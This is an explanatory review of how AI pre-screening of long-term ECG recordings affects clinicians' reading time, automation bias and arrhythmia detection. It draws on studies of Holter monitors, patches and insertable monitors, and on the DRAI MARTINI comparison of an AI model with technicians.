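# Clinician attention and automation bias when AI pre-screens long-term ECG recordings

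## How does a long ECG recording become a report, and where does AI come in?

An ambulatory electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity while a patient goes about daily life, for anything from 24 hours to several weeks. The recording is too long for anyone to read beat by beat, so software first flags the stretches that may contain an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Technicians and physicians spend most of their time on these flags. Older software followed rules that engineers wrote, while newer software uses a learned model, trained on large collections of labelled ECGs. In AI pre-screening, such a model analyses the whole recording before any person looks at it.

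For a physician, reviewing a list of AI flags is a different job from scrolling through a day of ECG signal. Whether patients are as safe with AI pre-screening depends partly on what the model misses, how carefully people check its labels, and whether they ever look at the parts of the recording it did not flag.

### Why a recording may last two weeks

Each normal heartbeat leaves the same few marks on an ECG. The P wave, a small bump, appears as the electrical impulse crosses the upper chambers of the heart (the atria). The QRS complex, a tall spike, follows as the impulse spreads through the lower chambers (the ventricles). The T wave appears as the ventricles recover. A reader can usually tell from the shape and spacing of these marks where a beat started and whether the impulse took its normal path.

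A standard resting ECG lasts ten seconds, which is long enough to record a constant abnormal rhythm but will almost always miss one that occurs occasionally for two minutes. The *2017 ISHNE‐HRS expert consensus statement on ambulatory ECG and external cardiac monitoring/telemetry* (Steinberg, Varma and colleagues, 2017) estimates how often each length of recording leads to a diagnosis. In patients with fainting, 24 to 48 hours of recording leads to a diagnosis in 1 to 5% of cases, one to four weeks in 15 to 25%, and up to three years with a device under the skin in 30 to 50%. In patients with palpitations, one or two days of recording leads to a diagnosis in 10 to 15% of cases, and one to four weeks in 70 to 85%. These are an expert committee's rounded estimates, and the yield in any one clinic depends on how often its patients have symptoms.

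Longer recordings contain more heartbeats to review. *Noise-Resilient Automatic Interpretation of Holter ECG Recordings* (Egorov, Sokolova and colleagues, 2020) used 5,095 recordings of about a day each. The 6.5 million beats with an abnormally wide QRS complex made up 1.2% of the total, which implies about 104,000 beats a day. At 100,000 beats a day, a 14-day recording contains 1.4 million beats, and a reader who spent a tenth of a second on each would need nearly 40 hours for one patient.

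### The devices and the rhythms

The Holter monitor, the oldest device still in common use, is a small recorder wired to electrodes on the chest. Patients usually wear it for 24 to 48 hours. A patch sticks to the skin without wires and records for up to 14 days. Mobile cardiac telemetry sends the signal wirelessly to a reading centre, where technicians analyse events and alert the patient's caregivers. An insertable cardiac monitor sits under the skin and monitors the heart rhythm for years, up to five according to *Access and reimbursement of ambulatory cardiac monitoring across Europe*. It stores only the episodes its detector selects, each lasting a few seconds to several minutes, so nobody can review the rest later.

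Patches have made two-week recordings practical, but most record only a single lead, one electrical view of the heart, from two electrodes that sit close together. Steinberg and colleagues point out that readers can recognise most false signals by comparing channels, when one shows what looks like a dangerous rhythm while the other shows ordinary beats continuing. A single-lead patch doesn't allow this comparison. Patches may also pick up more noise, as *Comparative Performance of Patch-Type and Lead-Type Wearable Electrocardiogram Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports from routine practice. Features vary too. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (Ikeda, Ashihara and colleagues, 2025) surveys devices on sale in Japan and lists patches with a button for marking symptoms, at least one without, and an AI service that specialises in a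 single arrhythmia, atrial fibrillation.

In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria fire chaotically and the ventricles beat at irregular intervals. AF can cause clots and raises the risk of stroke about fivefold. Supraventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles, usually with narrow QRS complexes. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, usually with wide QRS complexes, and a long run can be fatal. A pause is a gap in which no beat comes. In atrioventricular block, the impulse from the atria reaches the ventricles late, only some of the time (second-degree block), or never (third-degree or complete block). Premature beats are single beats that come too early, from the atria or the ventricles, and most people have some.

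A critical arrhythmia is one serious enough that missing it could harm the patient, but each study defines it differently. Fiorina, Maupain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*, counted pauses of 2.5 seconds or longer. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, compared an AI model with technicians in the DRAI MARTINI study and set the threshold for a critical pause at 3.5 seconds. The definitions of ventricular tachycardia differ even more. The first group counts a fast run of four or more ventricular beats as a major abnormality, while the second considers a run critical only if it lasts at least ten seconds at 120 beats a minute or more. Both groups count AF that lasts 30 seconds or longer. Because definitions vary, detection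 rates from different studies often can't be compared directly.

### From raw signal to flag

After a patient has worn a patch for, say, two weeks and posted it back, software filters out the slow drift caused by breathing, the tremor of muscles and the hum of mains electricity. Then it looks for beats. On 291 day-long test recordings judged by a committee of three cardiologists, Egorov and colleagues' neural network found 99.3% of beats, and two commercial packages found 98.9% and 96.8%. At 100,000 beats a day, they would miss roughly 700, 1,100 and 3,200 beats respectively. A missed beat can look like a pause, and a muscle twitch that the software mistakes for a beat can look like a premature beat.

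The next safeguard is marking noise. Movement and loose electrodes can produce signals that look very much like AF or ventricular tachycardia, and a failing contact can look like a pause or a block. The model that Johnson and colleagues tested includes a separate classifier for long gaps between beats, which its developers trained on 11,670 strips with a true standstill and 20,292 with noise or a failing electrode. But if the software labels a stretch containing a real arrhythmia as unreadable, the arrhythmia drops out of the analysis unless a person checks.

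The software then labels the beats and the rhythm. Labelling beats is harder than finding them. In the same test by Egorov and colleagues, one commercial package recognised only 31.8% of the wide beats. Cardiologists who corrected that package's output raised the figure to 87.2%, which still left about one wide beat in eight without the right label. The group's own model reached 91.7%. For rhythm, the platform in the study by Fiorina and colleagues assigns labels to every ten seconds of signal. The labels are normal (sinus) rhythm, AF or the related atrial flutter, another supraventricular tachycardia, atrioventricular block, ventricular tachycardia, and noise. A one-day recording contains 8,640 ten-second segments, and a two-week recording contains about 121,000.

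Flagging condenses the labels into something a person can read. The software joins neighbouring pieces into episodes and keeps those that meet its thresholds. With a 30-second threshold, a 25-second run of AF produces no AF finding, even if the model has labelled every beat correctly.

Next, a technician confirms, relabels or deletes the flagged episodes and picks examples for the report. A physician then over-reads, which means checking and correcting an interpretation that software or a technician has already made. The physician may have the whole recording or only the report. NICE, the body that assesses medical products for the health service in England, describes the Zio XT patch service in *The technology*. According to that description, the manufacturer's technicians oversee the algorithm, and the company then sends the prescriber a technical report for "final analysis and interpretation".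 The report lists arrhythmia episodes, when the patient pressed the button, how long the patient wore the patch, and how much of that time the software could analyse.

### One real workflow: the AMALFI trial

A large British trial used the same patch with one fewer human check. In *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues (2025) randomised 5,040 people aged 65 or over, with a raised risk of stroke and no known AF, to either usual care or a 14-day patch posted to them. Participants applied the patch themselves and then mailed it to the manufacturer, iRhythm. A deep-learning algorithm that could detect 13 arrhythmias, as well as sinus rhythm and noise, analysed the recording, and iRhythm's technicians reviewed and classified the "candidate findings". The study team in Oxford received a report through a secure website.

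The Oxford team did no classification or over-reading and required no further test to confirm AF, though general practitioners (GPs) could order one. Automated alerts picked out AF and other urgent findings, which went to the GP immediately. The other findings were atrial flutter, sustained ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, pauses of more than six seconds, and the more severe forms of atrioventricular block. Each GP also received an automatically generated letter, copied to the participant, stating whether AF was present and for how much of the time. Under the protocol, technicians review candidate findings, and nobody is assigned to read the rest of the signal.

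The team adopted the narrow letter after a pilot in which GPs received complete reports. Of 118 reports, 110 contained supraventricular tachycardia, 47 contained short runs of ventricular tachycardia, and only four contained neither AF nor any other incidental finding. The GPs had to investigate, and some patients went on to see cardiologists, mostly for findings of uncertain importance in people of that age. The team then sent complete reports only when there was a new AF diagnosis or another urgent finding, or when the GP or participant asked for one. This workflow therefore filters findings again after the algorithm, so a short run of ventricular tachycardia can get past the software and the technician and remain in the company's data, but not appear in the letter.

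iRhythm supplied the patches, the analysis and the technicians' time free of charge and, according to Wijesurendra and colleagues, had no role in the design, conduct or reporting of the trial. After two and a half years 6.8% of the patch group had a record of AF against 5.4% of the control group, as *Remote Screening for Asymptomatic Atrial Fibrillation* (2025) reports. That answers the trial's question, whether postal screening leads to more diagnoses. It cannot tell anyone how many arrhythmias the algorithm passed over, because nobody independently re-read the recordings.

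### Four ways to divide the reading

What separates one service from another, for the purposes of safety, is how much of the signal a person sees.

In full review with software help, a technician goes through the entire recording. Johnson and colleagues describe the routine at an American testing centre. Technicians there verified every event that a conventional algorithm had detected, re-marked noise, and inspected each moment at which the patient had reported a symptom. They also looked at the minutes with the fastest, slowest and average heart rate, and used software that groups beats by shape and plots the heart rate over time. Several of these checks lead the technician to places the algorithm has not flagged. (A patch without a symptom button removes one of them.)

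A second arrangement shows the flags first and keeps the full signal available. On the platform that Fiorina and colleagues studied, the physician gets a list of proposed episodes, a plot of heart rate over the day and the complete ECG, and can change any label. Manufacturers call access to the complete recording "full disclosure", but a physician in a hurry may accept the list without checking that recording.

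AMALFI uses flagged-only review with a technician, so people see only the flagged stretches of the recording. Direct-to-physician reporting also removes the technician. The AI model's findings go straight to the physician, who confirms or rejects the selected episodes. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that no health professional sees large amounts of the data in this arrangement.

In all of these arrangements, a human reader sees the model's false flags and can reject them. An arrhythmia the model missed can be caught only if someone looks at the unflagged signal. If readers see only flagged signal, adding a more skilled reader at the end can therefore remove false alarms but won't help with missed arrhythmias, unless the software flagged other episodes in the same patient.

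### Naming and counting the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses something because the machine did not point to it, or to a commission error, in which a person accepts a wrong output although the evidence against it was available. A cardiologist who has the full recording open, sees no flag on Thursday night and never scrolls there, and so misses a run of ventricular tachycardia, has made an omission error. One who signs off "atrial fibrillation" on a strip with clear, regular P waves has made a commission error. In flagged-only review an omission needs no lapse of attention, since the workflow itself withholds the signal. (Cardiology has an older use of the same words. Steinberg and colleagues mean by them the clinical consequences of a misreading: an unnecessary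 procedure, or a failure to treat.)

Four measures describe how well software or a reader performs against a reference standard, the judgement a study treats as the truth. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 recordings contain a critical arrhythmia.

| | Arrhythmia present | No arrhythmia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the recording | 48 | 95 | 143 |
| Software flags nothing | 2 | 855 | 857 |
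| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of recordings with an arrhythmia that the software flags, here 48 of 50, or 96%. Specificity is the share of arrhythmia-free recordings that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged recordings that contain an arrhythmia, here 48 of 143, or about 34%, so physicians will reject about two flagged recordings for each one they confirm. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged recordings that are free of arrhythmia, here 855 of 857, or 99.8%.

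That last figure makes the software look better than it is. A program that never flagged anything would score 95% on the same recordings, because 950 of them contain no arrhythmia. Predictive values also depend on how common arrhythmia is among the patients. If 200 of the 1,000 recordings contained an arrhythmia, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 71%, and the proportion of "nothing found" results that were wrong would rise from one in 429 to one in 91.

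The software's sensitivity depends on whether episodes or patients are counted. If a patient has twenty episodes of AF in two weeks and the software flags one, its sensitivity is 5% by episode and 100% by patient. The per-patient figure may be the right one for deciding whether the patient has AF at all, but it is badly misleading for working out how much of the time the heart spends in AF.

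## How much reading time does pre-screening save, and what happens to detection?

Workload can mean three things. Minutes per recording is the time a reader spends on one patient's ECG. Items reviewed is the number of flags, stored episodes or alerts that reach a person. Total workload is all the staff time a monitoring service uses over a week or a year, including phone calls, paperwork and any extra patients it takes on. One measure can fall while another stays the same. If software removes half the flags but the rest take twice as long to judge, readers save no time. A clinic that reads each Holter recording a quarter faster may use the time to read more recordings, leaving its total workload unchanged.

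Studies that timed readers have mostly used 24-hour Holter recordings, and the main ones did not use two-week patches, where the potential time saving is larger. Studies that counted items for review have mostly looked at insertable cardiac monitors.

### One thousand Holters in Paris

Fiorina and colleagues collected 1,000 consecutive 24-hour recordings made in 2018 at three hospitals in the Paris area, leaving out patients with a pacemaker or defibrillator. Experienced electrophysiologists (cardiologists who specialise in heart rhythm) read each recording in routine practice with a conventional rule-based program. A second group of cardiologists then read the same recordings on an AI platform made by the company Cardiologs, without knowing the first result. This group had less than five years' experience after training and had received one day's instruction on the platform.

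The median reading took 4.4 minutes on the AI platform and 6.0 minutes on the conventional one, a reduction of 27%. The physicians recorded their own times, and only 461 of the 1,000 recordings have times for both platforms. Fiorina and colleagues do not explain the missing times. If physicians tended to skip the timing on long, difficult recordings, the medians are too low, and the size of the error on each platform is unknown.

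Both figures describe partial readings. *Recognition of Supraventricular Arrhythmias in Holter ECG Recordings by ECHOView Color Map* reports a median of 3,491 pages for one day of three-lead ECG in a series of 86 patients. Reading that many pages in six minutes would mean turning nearly ten a second. The electrophysiologists already relied on software to show them where to look, so a learned model saved 27% compared with older software.

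For detection, the team looked for five abnormalities, and 22.2% of the recordings contained at least one. The team had agreed in advance to tolerate a detection rate up to ten percentage points lower on the AI platform, a limit known as the non-inferiority margin. That is generous, since ten points would mean 22 extra misses among the 222 recordings with a major abnormality. In the event the overall rate was 95.6% on both platforms, with an uncertainty of 2.1 points either way. The sensitivities for individual arrhythmias were less alike:

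| Abnormality | AI platform, less experienced cardiologists | Conventional platform, electrophysiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia | 97% | 68% |
| AF, flutter or atrial tachycardia | 98% | 91% |
| Severe atrioventricular block | 93% | 57% |
| Premature ventricular beats above 10% of all beats | 96% | 87% |
| Pauses | 95% | 100% |

Only the differences for ventricular tachycardia and AF were statistically significant. The AI readings produced slightly more false AF findings (specificity 98% versus 100%), mostly because the model misclassified a fast but normal rhythm as AF. All the sensitivities are probably somewhat too high. An expert reviewed only the cases on which the two readings disagreed, so an arrhythmia that both groups missed usually counted as absent.

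Fiorina and colleagues attribute the 29-point gap for ventricular tachycardia mostly to runs of exactly four beats, which last about two seconds. Those runs would not have counted as critical under the ten-second threshold that Johnson and colleagues used in DRAI MARTINI, though a cardiologist may want to know about them in a patient with a damaged heart. The gap therefore does not mean that electrophysiologists missed a third of the long, dangerous runs.

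### Different software, different readers

The two platforms also had different readers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the people using it. Fiorina and colleagues argue that this made the test harder for the AI, because its readers had less experience and hardly knew the platform, while the electrophysiologists knew theirs well. That is a fair point about skill, but the electrophysiologists were doing their ordinary clinical work, while the AI's readers were reading for a study with a fixed list of five abnormalities. A busy specialist may see a four-beat run and decide not to record it, which the study would count as a miss. Speed is just as hard to interpret, because inexperienced readers may work slowly, or they may accept the software's list more readily and finish early.

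An earlier, smaller evaluation avoided part of this problem by having the same people use both platforms. The conference abstract *AI-based strategy enables faster Holter ECG analysis with equivalent clinical accuracy*, by Fiorina, Marijon and colleagues, reports on four electrophysiologists who analysed 159 Holters from one hospital, chosen from a set with many arrhythmias. Average reading time was 6.65 minutes with AI and 11.5 minutes without, a 42% reduction, although none of the four had used the AI platform before a six-hour training session.

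When the same readers worked with and without AI, the AI advantage for ventricular tachycardia disappeared. They classified 92.5% of recordings correctly with AI and 96.2% without it. That is about 12 errors against 6, a difference that could be due to chance. About 48 of the recordings contained ventricular tachycardia. Even if all six errors on the conventional platform were misses, the readers would still have found 42 of 48, or 88%, far above the 68% in the later study. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the abstract does not define ventricular tachycardia and the study's patients were sicker than average. Still, they suggest that the 68% was due in large part to how electrophysiologists report in routine practice.

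Philips, which markets the Cardiologs platform, advertises a 42% reduction in analysis time alongside detection rates of 97% against 68% for ventricular tachycardia, implying that a buyer can expect both. The figures come from different studies. The readers who saved 42% of their time detected ventricular tachycardia no better than before, and the group that detected more of it was 27% faster.

The company was close to the 2022 study as well. Fiorina was a medical expert for Cardiologs, three co-authors were employees and a fourth had co-founded it, though the French national medical research institute paid for the work. A Spanish evaluation of the same software on 498 Holters, *The inclusion of a Holter Reading software in the clinical practice* (2025), concludes that it could save time by recognising normal recordings. Its abstract reports agreement between software and cardiologists but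 no minutes. (The journal published a correction to the article in June 2026.)

*Electrocardiogram (ECG) patch monitoring for the detection of cardiac rhythm abnormalities* (2025), an assessment by the Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG), describes a study in which patients wore a Holter and a Zio XT patch during the same 24 hours. The Holter detected 11 arrhythmias that the patch service did not report. The investigators attributed nine of these misses to errors by the patch's algorithm and its human reviewers.

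### Fewer episodes from insertable monitors

Manufacturers set the detectors in insertable cardiac monitors to be very sensitive, so clinics receive many false episodes. *Implantable cardiac monitors* (Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites registries in which up to 80% of all detections were false. Several companies now filter the transmitted episodes with a second program. This is narrower than pre-screening a whole recording, since the program doesn't receive the signal that the detector discarded. But in both cases, an arrhythmia that the program filters out may go unread.

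Bisignani and colleagues tested SmartECG, a Biotronik filter that uses signal processing to check four types of detection and adds AI for AF. They applied it to 61,517 short ECGs from 368 patients, most of whom had a monitor because of fainting or an unexplained stroke. SmartECG labelled 42.8% of the ECGs as false, ranging from 29% of suspected slow rhythms to 86% of suspected pauses. For the average patient, the number left to read fell from 147 to 84 a year.

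The team timed nine reviewers at five hospitals during normal work. They read 1,972 ECGs in 18 hours and 44 minutes, or about 34 seconds each. At that speed, 147 ECGs take about 83 minutes and 84 take about 48, so the filter would save about 35 minutes per patient per year. A clinic with 100 such patients would save just under 60 hours a year.

Reading rates varied widely around this average, from 27 ECGs an hour at the slowest hospital to 150 at the fastest. Reading 63 fewer ECGs per patient per year would therefore save 140 minutes at the slowest hospital but only 25 at the fastest. Physicians did the reading at the two slowest hospitals, but those hospitals timed only 95 ECGs in total, too few to say whether physicians are generally slower than nurses and technicians.

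All these savings assume that reviewers ignore every ECG that SmartECG labels as false. The software still displays those ECGs, and a reviewer who glances at each one saves less time but has a chance to catch the filter's mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that each remaining ECG still takes 34 seconds, an assumption Bisignani and colleagues question. Extrapolation from the sample of 2,000 ECGs that physicians checked for the study suggests that true arrhythmias would make up roughly 37% of the ECGs before filtering and 65% after it. True arrhythmias take longer to handle, and the false ones left after filtering may be harder to dismiss than those removed. If so, removing 43% of the ECGs would save less than 43% of the reading time.

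### What the filter costs in detection

A board of three physicians judged the sample, which had 500 ECGs each of suspected AF, slow rhythm, pause and fast rhythm. They found 708 true arrhythmias, and SmartECG had rejected 15 of them: five episodes of AF, six slow rhythms and four fast ones. After adjusting for how often each type occurs, Bisignani and colleagues estimated that SmartECG rejects 2.6% of true arrhythmias.

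If the sample's error rates held for all the ECGs, about 1.3 of the 63 episodes SmartECG removes per patient per year would be true episodes. A wrong rejection matters less if the patient has other episodes. Of the 15 patients with a rejected arrhythmia, 12 had the same type correctly accepted earlier or within the next three days. For another, the filter rejected a slow rhythm but accepted a pause on the same day. The last two had no further episode of the same type evaluated before observation ended. Most of these patients would probably have been diagnosed anyway, but a monitor sometimes records the decisive episode only once.

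The 2.6% covers only the filter's losses among episodes the implanted device had already detected, so it excludes arrhythmias the device missed. AF was also hard for the physicians; the first two disagreed on 8.6% of those ECGs. Biotronik sponsored the study and employed at least one of its authors.

Results for other filters look similar or better. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* summarises several studies in which filters for these monitors removed 42 to 73% of false alerts and kept 95.6 to 99.4% of true atrial arrhythmias. In *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, a filter for the Assert-IQ monitor removed 183 of 252 false AF detections and kept all 1,004 true ones.

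Clinics may soon run one AI filter after another. The software company Implicity (2026) reports that its new algorithm, applied after the manufacturers' own AI, removed 61.6% of the remaining false alerts in interpretable episodes and kept 98.3% of the true ones. The US Food and Drug Administration had not cleared that version when the company issued its press release. Losses accumulate across filters. If the first keeps 97.4% of true episodes and the second keeps 98.3% of those, 95.7% reach a reader, so the total loss is larger than the loss reported for the second filter alone.

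### From fewer alerts to staff hours

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) compared alerts from 19,320 patients at 140 American clinics. About a third had Medtronic's LINQ II monitor, whose episodes pass through the company's AccuRhythm AI. Unlike SmartECG, AccuRhythm hides from clinicians the episodes it classifies as false. The other patients had monitors without this kind of filter, made by Medtronic and three competitors.

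The team counted non-actionable alerts, meaning those that technicians at the monitoring company Octagos Health dismissed without forwarding to a clinician. Some were false, while others were true but repetitive, such as AF in a patient already on the right medication. For a clinic with 600 patients, the count scales to 2,110 such alerts a year with AI and 5,078 without, a reduction of 58.5%.

The study compared products without adjusting for patients' ages, why they had a monitor or how their clinics had programmed it. Among the monitors without AI, the rate varied from about 7 alerts per patient per year for Medtronic and Biotronik to 13 for Boston Scientific. Medtronic's AI-equipped LINQ II had 50% fewer non-actionable alerts than the company's other monitors. This comparison is probably a better guide to the effect of the AI, though LINQ II is also a newer device. The study did not test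 whether AccuRhythm had removed any true arrhythmias. Medtronic paid the publication fee and employed two of the authors, and two others held shares in Octagos.

Katapadi and colleagues estimated staff time rather than measuring it, multiplying the number of alerts by 11.3 minutes to get 956 hours a year without AI and 397 with it. The 11.3 minutes come from *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients* (Seiler, Biundo and colleagues, 2021), for which observers with stopwatches spent a week at each of 11 clinics in the United States and Europe. The team, most of whom worked for Medtronic or the consultancy Deloitte, included every task that a transmission set off, such as logging in, documentation, scheduling and billing. They put the time for a non-actionable transmission from an insertable monitor at 11.3 minutes in the United States and 8.0 in Europe.

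That is about 20 times the 34 seconds that Bisignani and colleagues measured for reading one ECG. The units differ, since a transmission can contain several ECGs and reading is only part of the work. The choice between them, however, largely determines the result. Here are the hours saved per year in two studies, with the same fall in alerts and three different times per alert:

| Time per alert | Katapadi and colleagues: 2,968 fewer alerts | Scottish hospitals: 1,007 fewer alerts |
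|---|---|---|
| 11.3 minutes (US clinics, with administration) | 559 hours | 190 hours |
| 8.0 minutes (European clinics, with administration) | 396 hours | 134 hours |
| 34 seconds (reading one ECG) | 28 hours | 10 hours |

The figure of 11.3 minutes per alert is now a standard way to convert removed alerts into hours saved. *Continuous Monitoring with Implantable Loop Recorders After Cryoballoon Ablation* uses it to convert 102 removed episodes into 19 hours saved, without timing any reviews. Such studies may count alerts correctly, but their estimates of time saved depend on whether clinics spend about eleven minutes on an alert they are about to dismiss.

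### Scotland switches on a filter

The Scottish figures in the table come from *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026). On 25 May 2025, four hospitals switched on AccuRhythm for all their patients with a compatible monitor. The team compared alerts before and after in 445 patients, nearly all of whom had their monitor because of fainting. Each patient served as their own control, which avoids the comparison between different products and patients that weakens the American study.

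Staff saw 4,261 alerts in the year before the switch and 2,509 afterwards, a fall of 41%, but the algorithm caused only part of that fall. It suppressed 1,007 alerts in the second period, so without it staff would have seen 3,516, which is still 745 fewer than in the year before. The algorithm therefore reduced the number of alerts staff saw in the second period by 29% (1,007 of 3,516).

It is unclear why the 745 alerts disappeared. Staff may have reprogrammed some monitors. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* reports that transmissions fell by a median of 57% among patients whose monitors were reprogrammed, with no AI involved. In Scotland, 104 patients were also disconnected from remote monitoring at times, and a disconnected monitor sends no alerts. Chance could also have lowered the total, because 7% of the patients, about 31 people, produced more than 90%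 of the alerts, and a few of them may have had fewer in the second year. At one of the four hospitals, the number of alerts that staff viewed rose from 112 to 147, even though the algorithm had removed 31.

Alexander and colleagues state that they followed every patient for 12 months after the switch, but their paper appeared on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months after the switch. Either one of the dates or the length of follow-up must be wrong. If the second period was shorter than the first, the difference in length explains some of the fall.

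The 29% is much lower than the 88% of false AF alerts and 97% of false pause alerts that Katapadi and colleagues report AccuRhythm removed in its validation tests. This is partly because the algorithm checks only AF and pauses, while clinics also receive alerts for other rhythms. It also always passes on some episodes, including AF lasting more than an hour and episodes that coincide with symptoms. This protects patients from the filter's mistakes but leaves clinicians more to read. In *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence*, Arabia, Calvi and colleagues (2025) found that the height of the recorded heartbeat still affected how many alerts were false with AccuRhythm in use, so placing the monitor where the signal is strong also saves work.

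The Scottish study can't show whether detection suffered. The paper lists the suppressed alerts as 887 "false AF" and 120 "false pause", but the algorithm assigned these labels, and Alexander and colleagues report no independent check of them. They also did not assess clinical outcomes. The study included only patients who had a working monitor throughout both periods. Someone who received a pacemaker after their monitor revealed a dangerous pause would probably have been excluded, so the remaining patients may have had fewer true arrhythmias for a filter to miss.

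The team estimated that the suppressed alerts would have taken 185 to 218 hours a year to review, at 11 to 13 minutes each. That is about four hours a week across all four hospitals combined.

### What happens to the saved time

None of these studies tracked what staff did with the time they saved. Katapadi and colleagues suggest that staff can give more attention to critical patient care, and Alexander and colleagues suggest that hospitals can move staff to more valuable work. Both are plausible, but neither team collected data on them. It is also unknown whether readers slow down for ambiguous strips once the obvious ones are gone, which might improve detection.

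The only accounts of how clinics used the saved time come from companies, which choose their examples to sell software. In most of these accounts, the clinics analysed more recordings. Philips (2024) claims that the Cardiologs platform saved four days of electrophysiologist time a month at the Paris institute where Fiorina works, which had previously been too busy to analyse Holters for other hospitals. Cardiomatics' *How Poliklinika SERCE increased the number of Holter ECG examinations by 50%* describes the same pattern at a clinic with a backlog of more than 100 recordings. A physician there recalls previously spending from 30 minutes to more than an hour on each Holter, at least five times the Paris median, so the possible saving depends heavily on how a clinic worked beforehand. Cardiomatics also credits its software with an 80% time saving at a Swiss clinic that now analyses 68% more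 Holters and where most recordings last a week or longer.

Based on the Paris medians, reading time per recording fell by 27%, so a clinic that took on 36% more Holters would use up all the time it had saved. With 50% more, its readers would spend about 10% more time in total than before. This may still be worthwhile for patients on a waiting list, but readers would have more recordings to review each day, and Fiorina and colleagues warn that fatigue could change the results when recordings are longer.

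Pre-screening can also shift work from technicians to physicians. Johnson and colleagues report that in DRAI MARTINI, the AI model alone produced a median of 12 false-positive events per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 5 for technicians. If the AI's reports go directly to physicians, they have to reject these false positives themselves.

Measuring total workload requires recording all the time staff spend on a group of patients. Fitzgerald, May and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders*, though their trial did not involve AI. They assigned 100 Australian patients with an insertable monitor to either remote monitoring or office visits and followed them for about a year. Remote monitoring replaced nearly all the scheduled visits and cut the median time from an event to its diagnosis from 40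 days to zero. But physicians and technicians spent about as long on each patient, 33 minutes with remote monitoring and 29 with visits, because reviewing transmissions took up the time saved on visits.

Those 33 minutes, which exclude letters and scheduling, are also far below the 6.7 to 8.4 hours a year that Seiler and colleagues estimated for reviewing one patient's transmissions. Pre-screening can't save more review time than a clinic already spends. NICE recommended the Zio XT patch in 2020 on condition that hospitals collect information on the resources it uses, and five years later SHTG still called for more data on how patches affect routine care.

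## Can AI alone find the dangerous rhythms in a whole recording?

Removing the technician could save more labour than filtering alerts does, but patients then depend on the model to miss very little. The most direct evidence comes from DRAI MARTINI, in which Johnson and colleagues compared an AI model, DeepRhythmAI, with technicians on recordings lasting up to a month. The model missed far fewer critical arrhythmias than the technicians but raised more false alarms. The recordings were already several years old, so no physician used the model's findings to treat a patient.

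### The recordings and the two analyses

The team randomly sampled 14,606 patients whom American clinics had monitored between 2016 and 2019, most often because of palpitations, fainting, dizziness or suspected AF. The patients were 65 years old on average. They wore the PocketECG, a two-lead recorder from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics that keeps the complete signal. The recordings lasted 14 days on average and together contain 211,010 days of ECG, or roughly 21 billion heartbeats.

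As part of routine care, 167 certified technicians at a testing centre had analysed these recordings in full with the help of a rule-based program. They also knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, information the AI model did not have.

Johnson and colleagues then ran DeepRhythmAI, a group of neural networks, on the same raw signal. One network finds the heartbeats and marks unreadable stretches. Six more classify each beat, three using a wide stretch of signal that includes the trend in heart rate and three using the fine detail of the waveform. The software averages their answers, but a specialised classifier overrides that average for gaps of more than two seconds between beats. Medicalgorithmics trained the main networks on 1.7 million five-minute strips and then refined them on about 60,000 shorter ones. The training included none of the study's recordings.

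### Why only a complete miss counted

A panel of cardiologists could not check all 211,010 days of signal, so a script selected strips for them to review. It went through the recordings in random order and, for each type of arrhythmia, looked for episodes that the model, the technician or both had labelled. It cut out a 34-second strip containing one episode, taking at most one strip per method from each patient. It stopped when it had 500 strips for a critical arrhythmia or 250 for a less serious one, or when it ran out of recordings.

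AF is common, so the script filled the AF quota after searching only part of the sample. For ventricular tachycardia and complete atrioventricular block, the published rates imply that it searched all 14,606 recordings without reaching 500. Because the team knew how many recordings the script had searched for each rhythm, they could convert the panels' verdicts into rates per 1,000 patients.

The script produced 5,235 usable strips, including 2,236 on which the model or a technician had labelled a critical arrhythmia. The others showed milder arrhythmias, normal rhythm or noise, so the experts reviewing them could not assume that a strip contained something dangerous. These experts, mostly cardiologists, worked in 17 panels of three and did not know how the script had chosen a strip or how the model and the technician had labelled it. Each expert labelled every beat alone, and the panel then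 settled any differences. The work took each expert more than 30 hours, although all the strips together contain only about 49 hours of ECG.

The sampling also determined what could count as a miss. Suppose a recording contains nine episodes of AF, and the model labels four while the technician labels none. The script extracts one of those four. If the panel agrees that it shows AF, the model has found this patient's AF and the technician has missed it. If the technician had correctly labelled one of the nine episodes, neither would have a miss. A false negative in this study is therefore a patient in whom one method missed every episode of an arrhythmia and the other found at least one. Arrhythmias that both methods missed are not counted.

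In an account of the study on the publisher's website, Johnson and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that if a patient has seven episodes and the model finds five, the patient still gets the right diagnosis and treatment. That is reasonable when the decision depends only on whether the arrhythmia exists, but not when a physician needs to know how much of the time a patient spends in AF.

### What the model found and what it got wrong

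Counted this way, the model's sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The model missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44.3, or about 47 and 647 when scaled to the full sample.

PHRI, the Canadian research institute where two of the study's leaders work, describes these rates as 0.3% and 4.4% of patients. But the rates for the five critical rhythms add up almost exactly to the totals, so a patient probably counts twice if a technician missed two different arrhythmias.

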